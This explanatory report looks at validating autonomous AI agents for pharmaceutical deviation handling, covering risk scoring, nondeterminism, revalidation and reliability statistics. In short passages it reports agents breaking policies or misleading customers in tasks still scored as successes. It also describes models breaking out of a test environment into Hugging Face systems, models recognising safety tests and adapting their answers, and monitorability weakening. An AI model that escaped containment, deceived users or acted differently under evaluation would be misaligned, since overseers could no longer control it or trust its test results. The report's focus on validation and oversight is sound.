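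In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for hidden faults of this kind in a benchmark that simulates airline and retail customer service. They tested three models and found that 27% to 78% of the tasks counted as successes involved a violation, such as breaking a company policy or telling the customer something untrue. The percentages are rough because another AI model judged the violations and the benchmark contained contradictory scoring rules. Even the lowest figure is too high for a company to treat a good final result as proof that the agent acted properly.

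### The VITAL framework

Burugupalli and colleagues published VITAL in November 2026 as a procedure for validating trajectories. They work at AstraZeneca, the chip maker NVIDIA, the clinical research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine. They compared existing rules and standards, interviewed 18 experts and reviewed 113 sources, of which 98 discussed how models drift or keep learning, but only 5 discussed the limits of an agent's autonomy and the points where it needs approval. The existing standards covered intended use and data governance fairly well, but gave little detail on tool permissions, hand-offs between agents, or how to reconstruct what an agent did. AstraZeneca funded the project and the experts came from the drug, clinical research and computing industries, so VITAL mostly reflects the views of organisations that build or use such agents.

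The framework has four layers. First, a company describes the agent's intended use, including its data sources, the actions it must never take and what the company assumes about human oversight. It also scores the risk. Second, it sets up controls, such as giving the agent only the permissions it needs. Third, it tests how the agent plans, uses tools, retrieves information, works with other agents and interacts with people. These tests include repeated runs, missing data and deliberate attacks, and experts judge the results where no reference answer exists. Fourth, the company documents the evidence. The record should include failed tests and disagreements among experts, and state which configuration of the system the approval covers.

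Burugupalli and colleagues base the risk score on the agent's effective autonomy, which is what it could plausibly do with its tools, passwords and network connections if a control failed or an attacker got in. Its nominal autonomy is only what the workflow permits it to do. To show that controls do fail, they cite a 2026 security test in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

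The formula, which gave the deviation pipeline a score of 31.5, is:

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient

- *A* runs from 1, for an agent that only looks up information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time.
- *M_reversibility* and *M_transparency* are each 1, 1.25 or 1.5. They rise when an action is hard to undo or the agent's workings are hard to inspect.
- *M_patient* is 1 for no plausible effect on patients, 1.25 for an indirect effect, 1.5 if the agent affects who is eligible for a trial, and 3 for direct care or safety-critical actions.

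A score below 5 is "low", 5 to 10 is "moderate", 10 to 20 is "high", 20 to 35 is "very high", and 35 or above is "critical".

A hypothetical agent renews repeat prescriptions without a doctor's approval. It carries out a pre-approved action, so its autonomy, *A*, is 7. A pharmacist can cancel some renewals before patients collect the medicine, so the action is partly reversible (1.25). The agent's reasons are partly explainable (1.25), and it affects care directly, which gives a patient factor of 3. The score is 7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 3 = 32.8, which is "very high". As with the deviation pipeline, VITAL's patient rule raises the class to "critical". The rule covers any agent with a patient factor of 3 and an autonomy of 7 or more.

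If the agent only recommended renewals to a doctor, *A* would be 5 and the score 23.4, and the agent would stay in the "very high" class. But an *A* of 5 would be wrong if the agent's login also let it send prescriptions to the pharmacy, because its effective autonomy would still be 7. To justify the lower rating, the clinic would have to withdraw that permission, since instructing the agent to wait for the doctor would not be enough.

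Burugupalli and colleagues tested how much their choice of illustrative factors matters. With a narrower set of factors, three of their four example uses dropped a class. The prescription agent would score 7 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 2 = 16.9, or "high", but it would stay "critical" if the patient rule still covered direct care. The class given to the most dangerous agents therefore depends more on the rule than on the calculated score.

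The four example uses also show how far the framework is from unreviewed operation.

| Use | Score and class | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data on diseases and treatments | 10.0, high | The research question, patient group, analysis plan and final report |
| Ranking hospitals as trial sites | 6.9, moderate | Which sites to use |
| Forecasting enrolment and suggesting remedies | 11.7, high | Whether to act on a suggestion |
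| Comparing trial designs | 30.4, very high | The assumptions, the weights and the final design |

The data analysis and site ranking agents are based on real AstraZeneca systems, while the other two are illustrations. In all four, a person decides before anything happens, so they don't show how well VITAL would work for an agent that acts alone. The team plans a 12- to 18-month study of three to five agents. The study may measure whether different assessors assign the same risk class and how many known failures the tests detect.

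### Identical outputs, consistent decisions and correct decisions

If the deviation pipeline processes the same report about a leaking valve ten times, its outputs are identical only if every word matches. Its decision is consistent if it rates the deviation as high risk each time, even if the wording of its explanation changes. The decision is correct if the deviation really is high risk.

In Yagubyan's experiment, the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, but the wording of their final answers matched in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Where the order of tools was most stable, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% elsewhere. Differences in the values passed to the tools had no significant link with success, since many were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice". In a drug plant, however, a different batch number would matter.

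Agents can also reach the same decision while doing different things. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on invented financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, handled 50 faulty data records three times each. It made the same decision all three times on 84% of the records, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. One record showed a trade with a negative price. The agent chose to quarantine it in every run but called the tool that alerts a person in only one, a difference that comparing only the decisions would have missed. The reverse also happened when another model used the same sequence of tools on three cases but reached different decisions.

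The number of runs affects how consistent a model appears. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. Eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. A drug company should therefore ask how many runs a supplier's figure is based on before comparing it with another.

### Why identical inputs produce different outputs

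A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which should remove the variation between runs but often doesn't in practice.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. AI servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Two tokens with almost equal probabilities can therefore switch rank depending on how busy the server is, and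 the model generates the rest of its text from whichever token it outputs.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The lab gave a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical.

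This fix slows the server. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62% longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), later software reduced the slowdown to about 34%. It can also be much larger. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, fell by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can slow all the other requests in its batch, cutting throughput by 56%.

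Zhao and colleagues propose a method that produced 15% to 324% more text per second than the earlier fix. The server processes each incoming prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches of constant size, filling empty places with dummy entries. The method suits busy servers, since a quiet one would use most of its computation on dummy entries.

A company with 20 deviations a day could easily tolerate slower answers, but it may not control the server if it rents the model from a supplier. Zhao and colleagues also promise identical output only while the model, hardware and software stay the same. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another source of variation, the reuse of calculations from earlier requests to save time. It cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software that runs the model changed.

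### Whether determinism makes an agent safer

Europe's draft Annex 22 would exclude models with varying output from critical uses. Identical outputs are valuable because they let investigators rerun the pipeline and reproduce the failure if a batch harms somebody. They also let investigators attribute any difference in output after an update to the update. Even *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic models, cites tests in which accuracy on the same questions changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

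Variation also makes the pipeline easier to abuse. Suppose it rates each high-risk deviation as minor 4% of the time, at random. A manager who wants to ship a batch could submit the report three times and would have an 11.5% chance (1 − 0.96³) of getting at least one "minor" rating.

Critics of the determinism requirement can answer that a deterministic pipeline repeats its mistakes. A pipeline that always misses the same 20 of the 500 high-risk deviations misses as many, on average, as one that has a 4% chance of missing each. But the company can improve the random pipeline by running every report three times and acting on the highest rating. If the runs are independent, the expected number of misses falls to 500 × 0.04³, or 0.03 a year, while the deterministic pipeline still misses 20. Real models fall between the two, because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same difficult reports.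 The extra runs would also raise more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags 2% of the other 4,500 deviations, the total rises from 90 to about 265.

Determinism also guarantees the same output only for identical inputs. Two operators will describe the same leak in different words, and a deterministic model may rate one description as high risk and the other as minor.

The critics have the better argument about patient safety, which depends on how many wrong decisions take effect and how serious they are. Determinism helps mainly with investigations, and a company can get part of that benefit by keeping a full record of each run. The company should also decide in advance which run counts, so that nobody can resubmit a report until they get the answer they want.

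A company that accepts variation still has to prevent staff from blaming every failure on chance. In Pharmaceutical Online, Britt recommends measuring the normal rate of each type of failure during validation. Staff should then attribute a failure to random variation only after ruling out a fault they can locate. An agent that opens the document for the wrong tablet strength has a fault that staff can find and fix, and rerunning it may only repeat the error.

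### What has to stay the same

In July 2025 ISPE published a 290-page GAMP guide to AI. *ISPE GAMP AI Guide* (2026) is a summary of it by IntuitionLabs, a company that offers AI training to drug makers. The summary distinguishes between models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are frozen, models that developers retrain under control, and models that keep learning while in use. The guide calls for version control, change control, supplier oversight and monitoring, and makes the quality unit responsible for signing off the validation. The summary lists human oversight among the guide's principles but gives no scale like VITAL's for how much an agent may do alone.

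Freezing the weights keeps only part of an agent unchanged, because its behaviour also depends on its prompt (its written instructions), its tools and the documents it retrieves. If the deviation agent looks up similar past cases, the material it relies on changes every day. A case wrongly rated "minor" one day can become a precedent the next, even though nobody has changed the model. The company could let the agent retrieve only cases that experts have checked, and treat each new release of that collection as a change. In Pharmaceutical Online, Ulrich Köllisch similarly calls for controls on the whole flow of data, from the selection of documents to the generated answer.

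*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that suppliers may also change cloud models without notice. It advises companies to lock the exact model version, record it with every decision, and rerun a set of recorded cases at each update. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter. Whenever the supplier releases a new version, the company must suspend the affected agent until it passes validation again, and the framework allows no waivers for agents in its Tiers 1 and 2.

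Suspending the pipeline makes sense if the supplier has already replaced the version that the company validated. If that version is still available, the pipeline can keep using it while staff test the new one. Suspending it unnecessarily is also risky, because a two-week suspension would leave about 200 deviations to people who may be out of practice at rating them.

Burugupalli and colleagues want an agent revalidated after material changes to its model, prompts, tools, data sources, permissions or intended use, and leave companies to define "material". For the deviation pipeline, the company might define it as follows.

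| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | Rerun all stored cases and compare every decision |
| Prompt | Someone adds "keep explanations short" | Rerun all stored cases, since a small edit can change decisions |
| Tools or permissions | The agent gains the ability to edit records | Score the risk again, then test what the agent can now do |
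| Retrieved documents | A procedure gets a new temperature limit | Test the cases that depend on that limit |
| Server | The supplier moves the model to new hardware | Rerun a sample, and all cases if any decision changes |
| Intended use | A packaging site joins, or the company removes the reviewer | Validate the pipeline for the new use |

An update can introduce new misses even when the total stays the same. If the old and new versions each miss 8 of 500 stored high-risk reports, but only 2 reports are missed by both, the new version misses 6 that the old one caught. Staff should read all 6, because these misses may have a common cause, as the failures at Sachin Bhandari's client did.

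### Agreeing on changes in advance

US medical device makers can get permission for some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device's AI software, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. IntuitionLabs dates FDA's final guidance on these plans to August 2025. Mirto and colleagues point out that FDA's broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

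The plans do not apply to drug factories, but the company in the constructed example could write a similar plan for itself. It might accept a new model version only if it misses no more than 8 of the 500 stored high-risk reports, and no more at any one site than the current version does. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for staff to relax it when an update they have been waiting for fails.

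A device maker usually plans its own updates, but a drug company that rents a language model may learn about the next version only when the supplier announces it. The company can therefore specify in advance how it will test a new version, but not what will change. A plan for future changes also could not cover removing the human reviewer, because that alters the intended use.

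## How much reliability testing can show

The company in the constructed example could accept a new model version that misses no more than 8 of its 500 stored high-risk reports, or 1.6%, which is the miss rate the pipeline and its reviewer now achieve together. Because 500 reports are only a sample, a version with a true miss rate of 2.9% would still pass about 5% of the time. Before it removes the reviewer, the company has to decide how sure it wants to be about the true rate, and then work out how many test cases that takes.

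### Tests without a miss

Suppose the pipeline misses a share *p* of high-risk deviations. The chance that it rates *n* independent cases without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for a contaminated lot passing its sterility test. The company wants a pipeline with an unacceptable *p* to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

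n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. The last column shows how long the company would take to collect enough high-risk deviations, given that it records 500 a year.

| Miss rate to rule out | High-risk cases needed, with no miss | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 2 months |
| 1.6% | 186 | 4.5 months |
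| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 years |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 60 years |

Only high-risk cases count, and experts have to rate a report to find out whether it is high-risk. If testers draw reports at random from the year's 5,000, experts have to rate about 1,860 to find 186 high-risk ones.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good pipelines. A pipeline with a true miss rate of 0.8%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 186 cases, and even one that misses 1 in 1,000 fails 17% of the time.

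### Misses, subgroups and wrong answer keys

The company can allow some misses if it tests more cases. To rule out a miss rate of 1.6%, it needs 295 cases with at most one miss, or 392 with at most two. To give a pipeline with a true miss rate of 0.8% a four in five chance of passing, it needs to test about 1,215 cases and allow up to 12 misses. That is nearly two and a half years' worth of high-risk deviations.

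The company has to set the number of cases and the number of misses it will allow before testing starts. If testers add more cases after each miss until the result looks acceptable, a bad pipeline has more than a 5% chance of passing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting minimum results before the runs start, and suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes have worse consequences.

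Testing subgroups separately requires even more cases. If a packaging site produces 5% of the high-risk deviations, a random test of 186 will include about 9 from that site. Rating all nine correctly would rule out only miss rates above 28%. Collecting 186 cases from the site would take more than seven years, and collecting 186 of the new kinds of event that turn up 10 times a year would take almost nineteen. If the company tested ten sites separately, the pipeline was at the limit at all of them, and each test had a 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. For small groups, the company would do better to keep people reviewing the reports than to wait for enough data.

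All these numbers assume that the testers know the right answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used AI benchmark, and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. If 1% of the company's test cases that experts labelled high risk were not high risk, a perfect pipeline would appear to miss about 2 of the 186 and would have only a 15% chance of passing. Wrong labels can also hide misses, because cases that the experts underrate never enter the high-risk test set.

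### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers face far stricter targets than the drug company. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

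Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the bugs that testers have found and fixed to predict how reliable the software has become. They extrapolated from data on six experimental programs. For each program, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would have taken at least 45,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a test without failures. If she starts with no knowledge of the software and it runs for a time *t0* without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is:

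t0 / (t0 + t)

When *t* equals *t0*, this is 50%. An observer who wants an even chance of another billion hours without failure must therefore have already seen a billion. The same reasoning applies roughly to cases instead of hours. If a pipeline has rated 186 high-risk deviations without a miss, its chance of rating the next year's 500 without a miss is 186 / (186 + 500), or 27%.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and removing each one helps less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust it.

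The company can still test for a miss rate of 1.6%. Testing becomes difficult somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, where the company would need records going back years or decades.

### Ways around the limit

Butler and Finelli concede that testers can measure very low failure rates in a system that receives inputs slowly, if they can test it much faster than it normally runs. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. They thought this of little use for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but the deviation pipeline receives only 20 reports a day. If it takes a minute to process each report, it could process 30,000 in three weeks.

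The company would still need 30,000 different high-risk reports and a correct rating for each. At half an hour per report, one expert would need 15,000 hours, or about eight working years, to rate them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and also found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the answer key now mattered more.

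Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new cases needed. Suppose the pipeline's previous version rated 100 comparable high-risk reports without a miss. If the company counts those in full, it needs only 86 new cases to reach 186. If it thinks the versions differ enough to count each old case as half, it needs 136. How much to discount the old cases is a matter of judgement because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Earlier evidence also can't make up for testing that falls far short of the reliability claimed. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, has to believe the claim almost completely before testing starts.

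A good record with other products is weaker evidence of reliability than managers may expect. If a development method has produced an adequate system five times out of five, and the company knew nothing about the method beforehand, the estimated chance that the next system will be adequate is (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 86%.

Simpler design is a more promising answer. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should build critical systems with few interacting components, so that they can analyse the system's reliability and prove properties of its design. The company cannot simplify a language model this way, but it can limit which decisions the model makes, such as only those about temperature alarms in cold stores.

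Operating experience can eventually support stronger claims than any test. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the US, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But this experience comes too late for the first release decision, unless the company starts by letting the pipeline make a few low-risk decisions and expands gradually. It also counts as evidence only if someone finds out which of the pipeline's decisions were wrong.

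Engineers disagree about whether to put a number on software reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who think reliability figures waste resources and encourage self-delusion. The two reply that uncertainty remains whether or not anyone calculates it, and that if the calculation leaves little confidence in a system, it is useful to know that before release. They deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though others often credit them with a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it, which is a good reason for the company to calculate it for its own pipeline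 instead of borrowing a figure.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps before it rates a deviation, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability *q* and the steps fail independently, a trajectory of *k* steps succeeds with probability *q*^*k*. At 99% per step, the probability of success is about 90% over 10 steps and 61% over 50.

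Turning the formula round gives the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

k = ln(s) / ln(q)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance at about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. The deviation pipeline has five steps, so each must succeed about 99.7% of the time for the whole pipeline to succeed 98.4% of the time.

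The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose it notices and corrects 80% of its errors, for example when a database rejects a batch number that does not exist. The effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and success over 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. An agent is less likely to recover from reading the wrong document, because later steps may not reveal the mistake.

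If errors are not independent, the agent can do better or worse than the formula predicts. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of cases, perhaps because those reports are badly written, the agent succeeds 99% of the time however many steps it takes. If its error rate rises from 1% in the first 25 steps to 3% in the next 25, it completes only 36% of tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models' accuracy does change during long tasks and that models sometimes correct themselves, so the assumptions of constant accuracy and no self-correction both fail in practice.

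*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes one way a task's length itself causes errors. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software condenses it, and the summary may drop a safety rule that has not mattered so far. The deviation agent might start with an instruction never to release a batch while a sterility test is running, then lose that instruction after reading 40 documents. A test with only short investigations would not reveal this.

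Repeating each step and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If each attempt has a 1% error rate and the attempts are independent, at least two out of three will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But *LEAD* (2026), which studied long puzzles and algorithms, found that a single step on which the model is consistently wrong makes success practically impossible, even with majority voting. Average accuracy per step can completely hide such a step.

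Testers could check each of five steps 186 times instead of running 186 whole investigations. If all the checks succeed and the steps fail independently, they support the same 1.6% limit. But separate checks miss faults in the hand-offs between steps, such as the missing hospital capacity in the VITAL example. The company should therefore base its claim on tests of whole investigations and use the separate checks to locate faults.

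### How consistent agents are over repeated runs

Most benchmarks give each model one attempt per task. Researchers have recently begun to repeat each task and count how often a model succeeds on every attempt, which is closer to what a company needs to know when nobody will catch a bad run.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and could solve every family at least once. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 85.8%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions all right only 89% of the time.

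These questions are harder for models than a random selection of easy ones, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result applies less to a pipeline that reads text. The questions also involved no tools or long tasks.

Agents that carry out whole tasks vary more. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It completed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 all five times. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent attempted each of 107 planning and optimisation problems three times. It solved 11 of the 34 hard problems at least once, but only one all three times.

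| Test | Average single attempt | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, five best models (Kelly and colleagues) | 96–98% | 100% | 85.8% |
| 87 agent tasks, five attempts (*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*) | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| Easy optimisation problems, three attempts (*ORAgentBench*) | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| Hard optimisation problems, three attempts (*ORAgentBench*) | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

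The rows show how much a supplier can improve a figure by choosing which column to publish. They are not a ranking, since the tasks and the number of attempts differ.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. They scored consistency on each task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure separates consistency from correctness.

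Consistency remained modest across all the models. Over the two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. That weakness matters for deviation reports because operators word them differently.

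Recent models had become better at stating how confident they should be on average, but not reliably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse at this on the general assistant tasks. A pipeline that passes uncertain cases to staff depends on this second ability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They tested no models released since mid-2026 and tried only one set of supporting software per benchmark.

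They also had to discard 24 of the 50 customer service tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them. On the remaining 26, the models' accuracy and confidence estimates both looked better. Some of the apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers being marked wrong.

A pass or fail result can hide variation that matters. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small models handle 50 simulated clinical tasks, with five runs per task at each of two randomness settings. At the higher setting, the larger model placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the differences included a changed dose, test or recorded value. Yet the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing mark in 22 of the 43. These models passed less than a third of the tasks and are far weaker than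 the best available, so the rates don't apply to stronger models.

Repeated runs on the same reports add less evidence about the miss rate than the same number of runs on new reports. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same task accounted for the rest. If that held for the deviation pipeline, running 186 reports five times each would give 930 results but only as much information as about 226 separate reports. The company should therefore spend most of its effort finding more reports. Repeated runs can still help separate reports that the pipeline always gets wrong from those it gets wrong occasionally.

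Even the measure of consistency can be unstable. The same Sonnet configuration gave varying results on 25% of the 87 tasks in one series of runs and on 46% of a 50-task subset in another. At the first rate, a random subset of 50 would contain about 13 varying tasks on average, but the second series found 23.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

A sample size calculation applies to a pipeline in use only if the pipeline behaves as it did in the test. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call this the transport assumption and point out that their method for auditing agents does not test it.

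Reliability testing most often fails because the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose the company tests 400 high-risk reports from sterile plants, with 4 misses, and 100 from packaging sites, with 10 misses. The overall miss rate is 2.8%. If only 5% of the high-risk reports in use will come from packaging sites, the expected miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this kind of reweighting for AI systems in general, using a model of how often each class of situation will occur. Reweighting cannot correct for a class that the test left out, and the result is very uncertain when a class has few test cases but makes up a large share of real ones.

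Inputs also change after the test. If the company buys another packaging business and the share rises from 5% to 12%, the expected miss rate rises from 1.45% to 2.1%, above the limit, even though the model hasn't changed. The company can recalculate the miss rate as long as the rates within each group stay the same, but not if staff start to write differently, for instance because they have noticed that short reports get a batch released sooner. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time.

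A failure rate measured on a random sample doesn't predict how often the pipeline will fail when someone is trying to deceive it. The pipeline may miss only 1 in 10,000 ordinary reports, but someone who wants to ship a bad batch will look for the wording that it misses. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that safeguards were improving but that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The company therefore needs to have people try to deceive the pipeline, as well as test it on a random sample.

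How many attempts an attacker gets, and whether a failure erases their progress, can matter as much as the test results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a harmful task with four stages, where an agent fails all ten test attempts at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. This is another reason to stop staff from resubmitting a deviation report until they get the rating they want.

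### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects a test may also give the answers evaluators want instead of acting as it would in daily use. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being evaluated, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

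This concern applies mainly to agents built on advanced general-purpose models. A small classifier trained only to sort deviation reports is unlikely to distinguish a test from ordinary work, though it can still fail in all the other ways.

More test cases do not help if the model recognises them as tests. Suppose an agent misses 0.5% of high-risk deviations when it detects a test and 4% otherwise. A test of 10,000 recognisable cases would measure the 0.5% rate precisely. If the company has 500 high-risk deviations a year, it would expect 2 or 3 misses based on the test, but the agent would miss about 20.

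The company could make the test harder for the agent to recognise by using real past reports in their original format, connecting the agent to realistic copies of its usual databases, and mixing test cases into its normal work while blocking the release of their batches. Experts would have to rate a sample of live cases, including cases the agent had called minor, because comparing overall figures from the test and live use would not be enough. In this example, the share of all deviations that the agent correctly rates as high risk would fall from 9.95% in the test to 9.6% in use. In a year with 5,000 deviations, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

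The company could also monitor the agent once it is in use, but this may become harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

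## Data integrity when software acts and keeps the records

Monitoring an agent in use and investigating its decisions later both depend on records of what it did. An inspector who arrives two years after a batch has shipped can judge a decision only from what the company kept. Data integrity means that records are complete, accurate and traceable to who or what made them, and when.

When a laboratory technician types a test result into a computer, a person acts and software keeps the record. The deviation pipeline both acts and keeps the record. Once the company in the constructed example removes the reviewer, nobody sees a decision before it takes effect, and a false or missing record could hide a mistake permanently.

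Software can keep good records and still make bad decisions. According to *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK medicines regulator MHRA, the controls that protect a record's integrity do not necessarily ensure the quality of its data. For example, if a scale reads 2 kg too high, its record can meet every integrity control and still show the wrong weight.

### The ALCOA+ attributes

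Regulators summarise data integrity as ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. MHRA expects the same of companies whichever acronym they use. The table applies the nine attributes to an automatic scale that weighs ingredients.

| Attribute | Meaning | What it demands of the scale |
|---|---|---|
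| Attributable | It is clear who or what made or changed the entry | Store the scale's identity and the operator's login with each weight |
| Legible | People can read the entry and understand it in only one way | Show "3.5" with its unit, material and batch |
| Contemporaneous | The entry dates from the moment of the event | Save each weight at once, not at the end of the shift |
| Original | It is the first capture of the information, or a verified copy | Keep the scale's own file, not just a figure retyped elsewhere |
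| Accurate | It is a truthful account of what happened | Calibrate the scale and validate the software that stores its readings |
| Complete | Nothing needed to reconstruct the event is missing | Keep failed and repeated weighings |
| Consistent | Order, units and formats follow one system | Use one clock and one unit |
| Enduring | It lasts for the whole retention period | Back up the file and keep software that can open it |
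| Available | People entitled to see it can find and read it | Let an inspector search by batch |

PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, the July 2025 draft of Europe's chapter on documentation, adds a tenth attribute, "traceable", and calls the list ALCOA++. Under the draft, staff would have to be able to follow a record's history, changes and location. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that by April 2026 the drafters had finished reviewing comments on this chapter but still had about 2,900 to review on the revised Annex 11.

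### Audit trails, access rights and signatures

An audit trail is a secure, time-stamped log of who or what created, changed or deleted a record. *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) sets the US requirement for one. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record.

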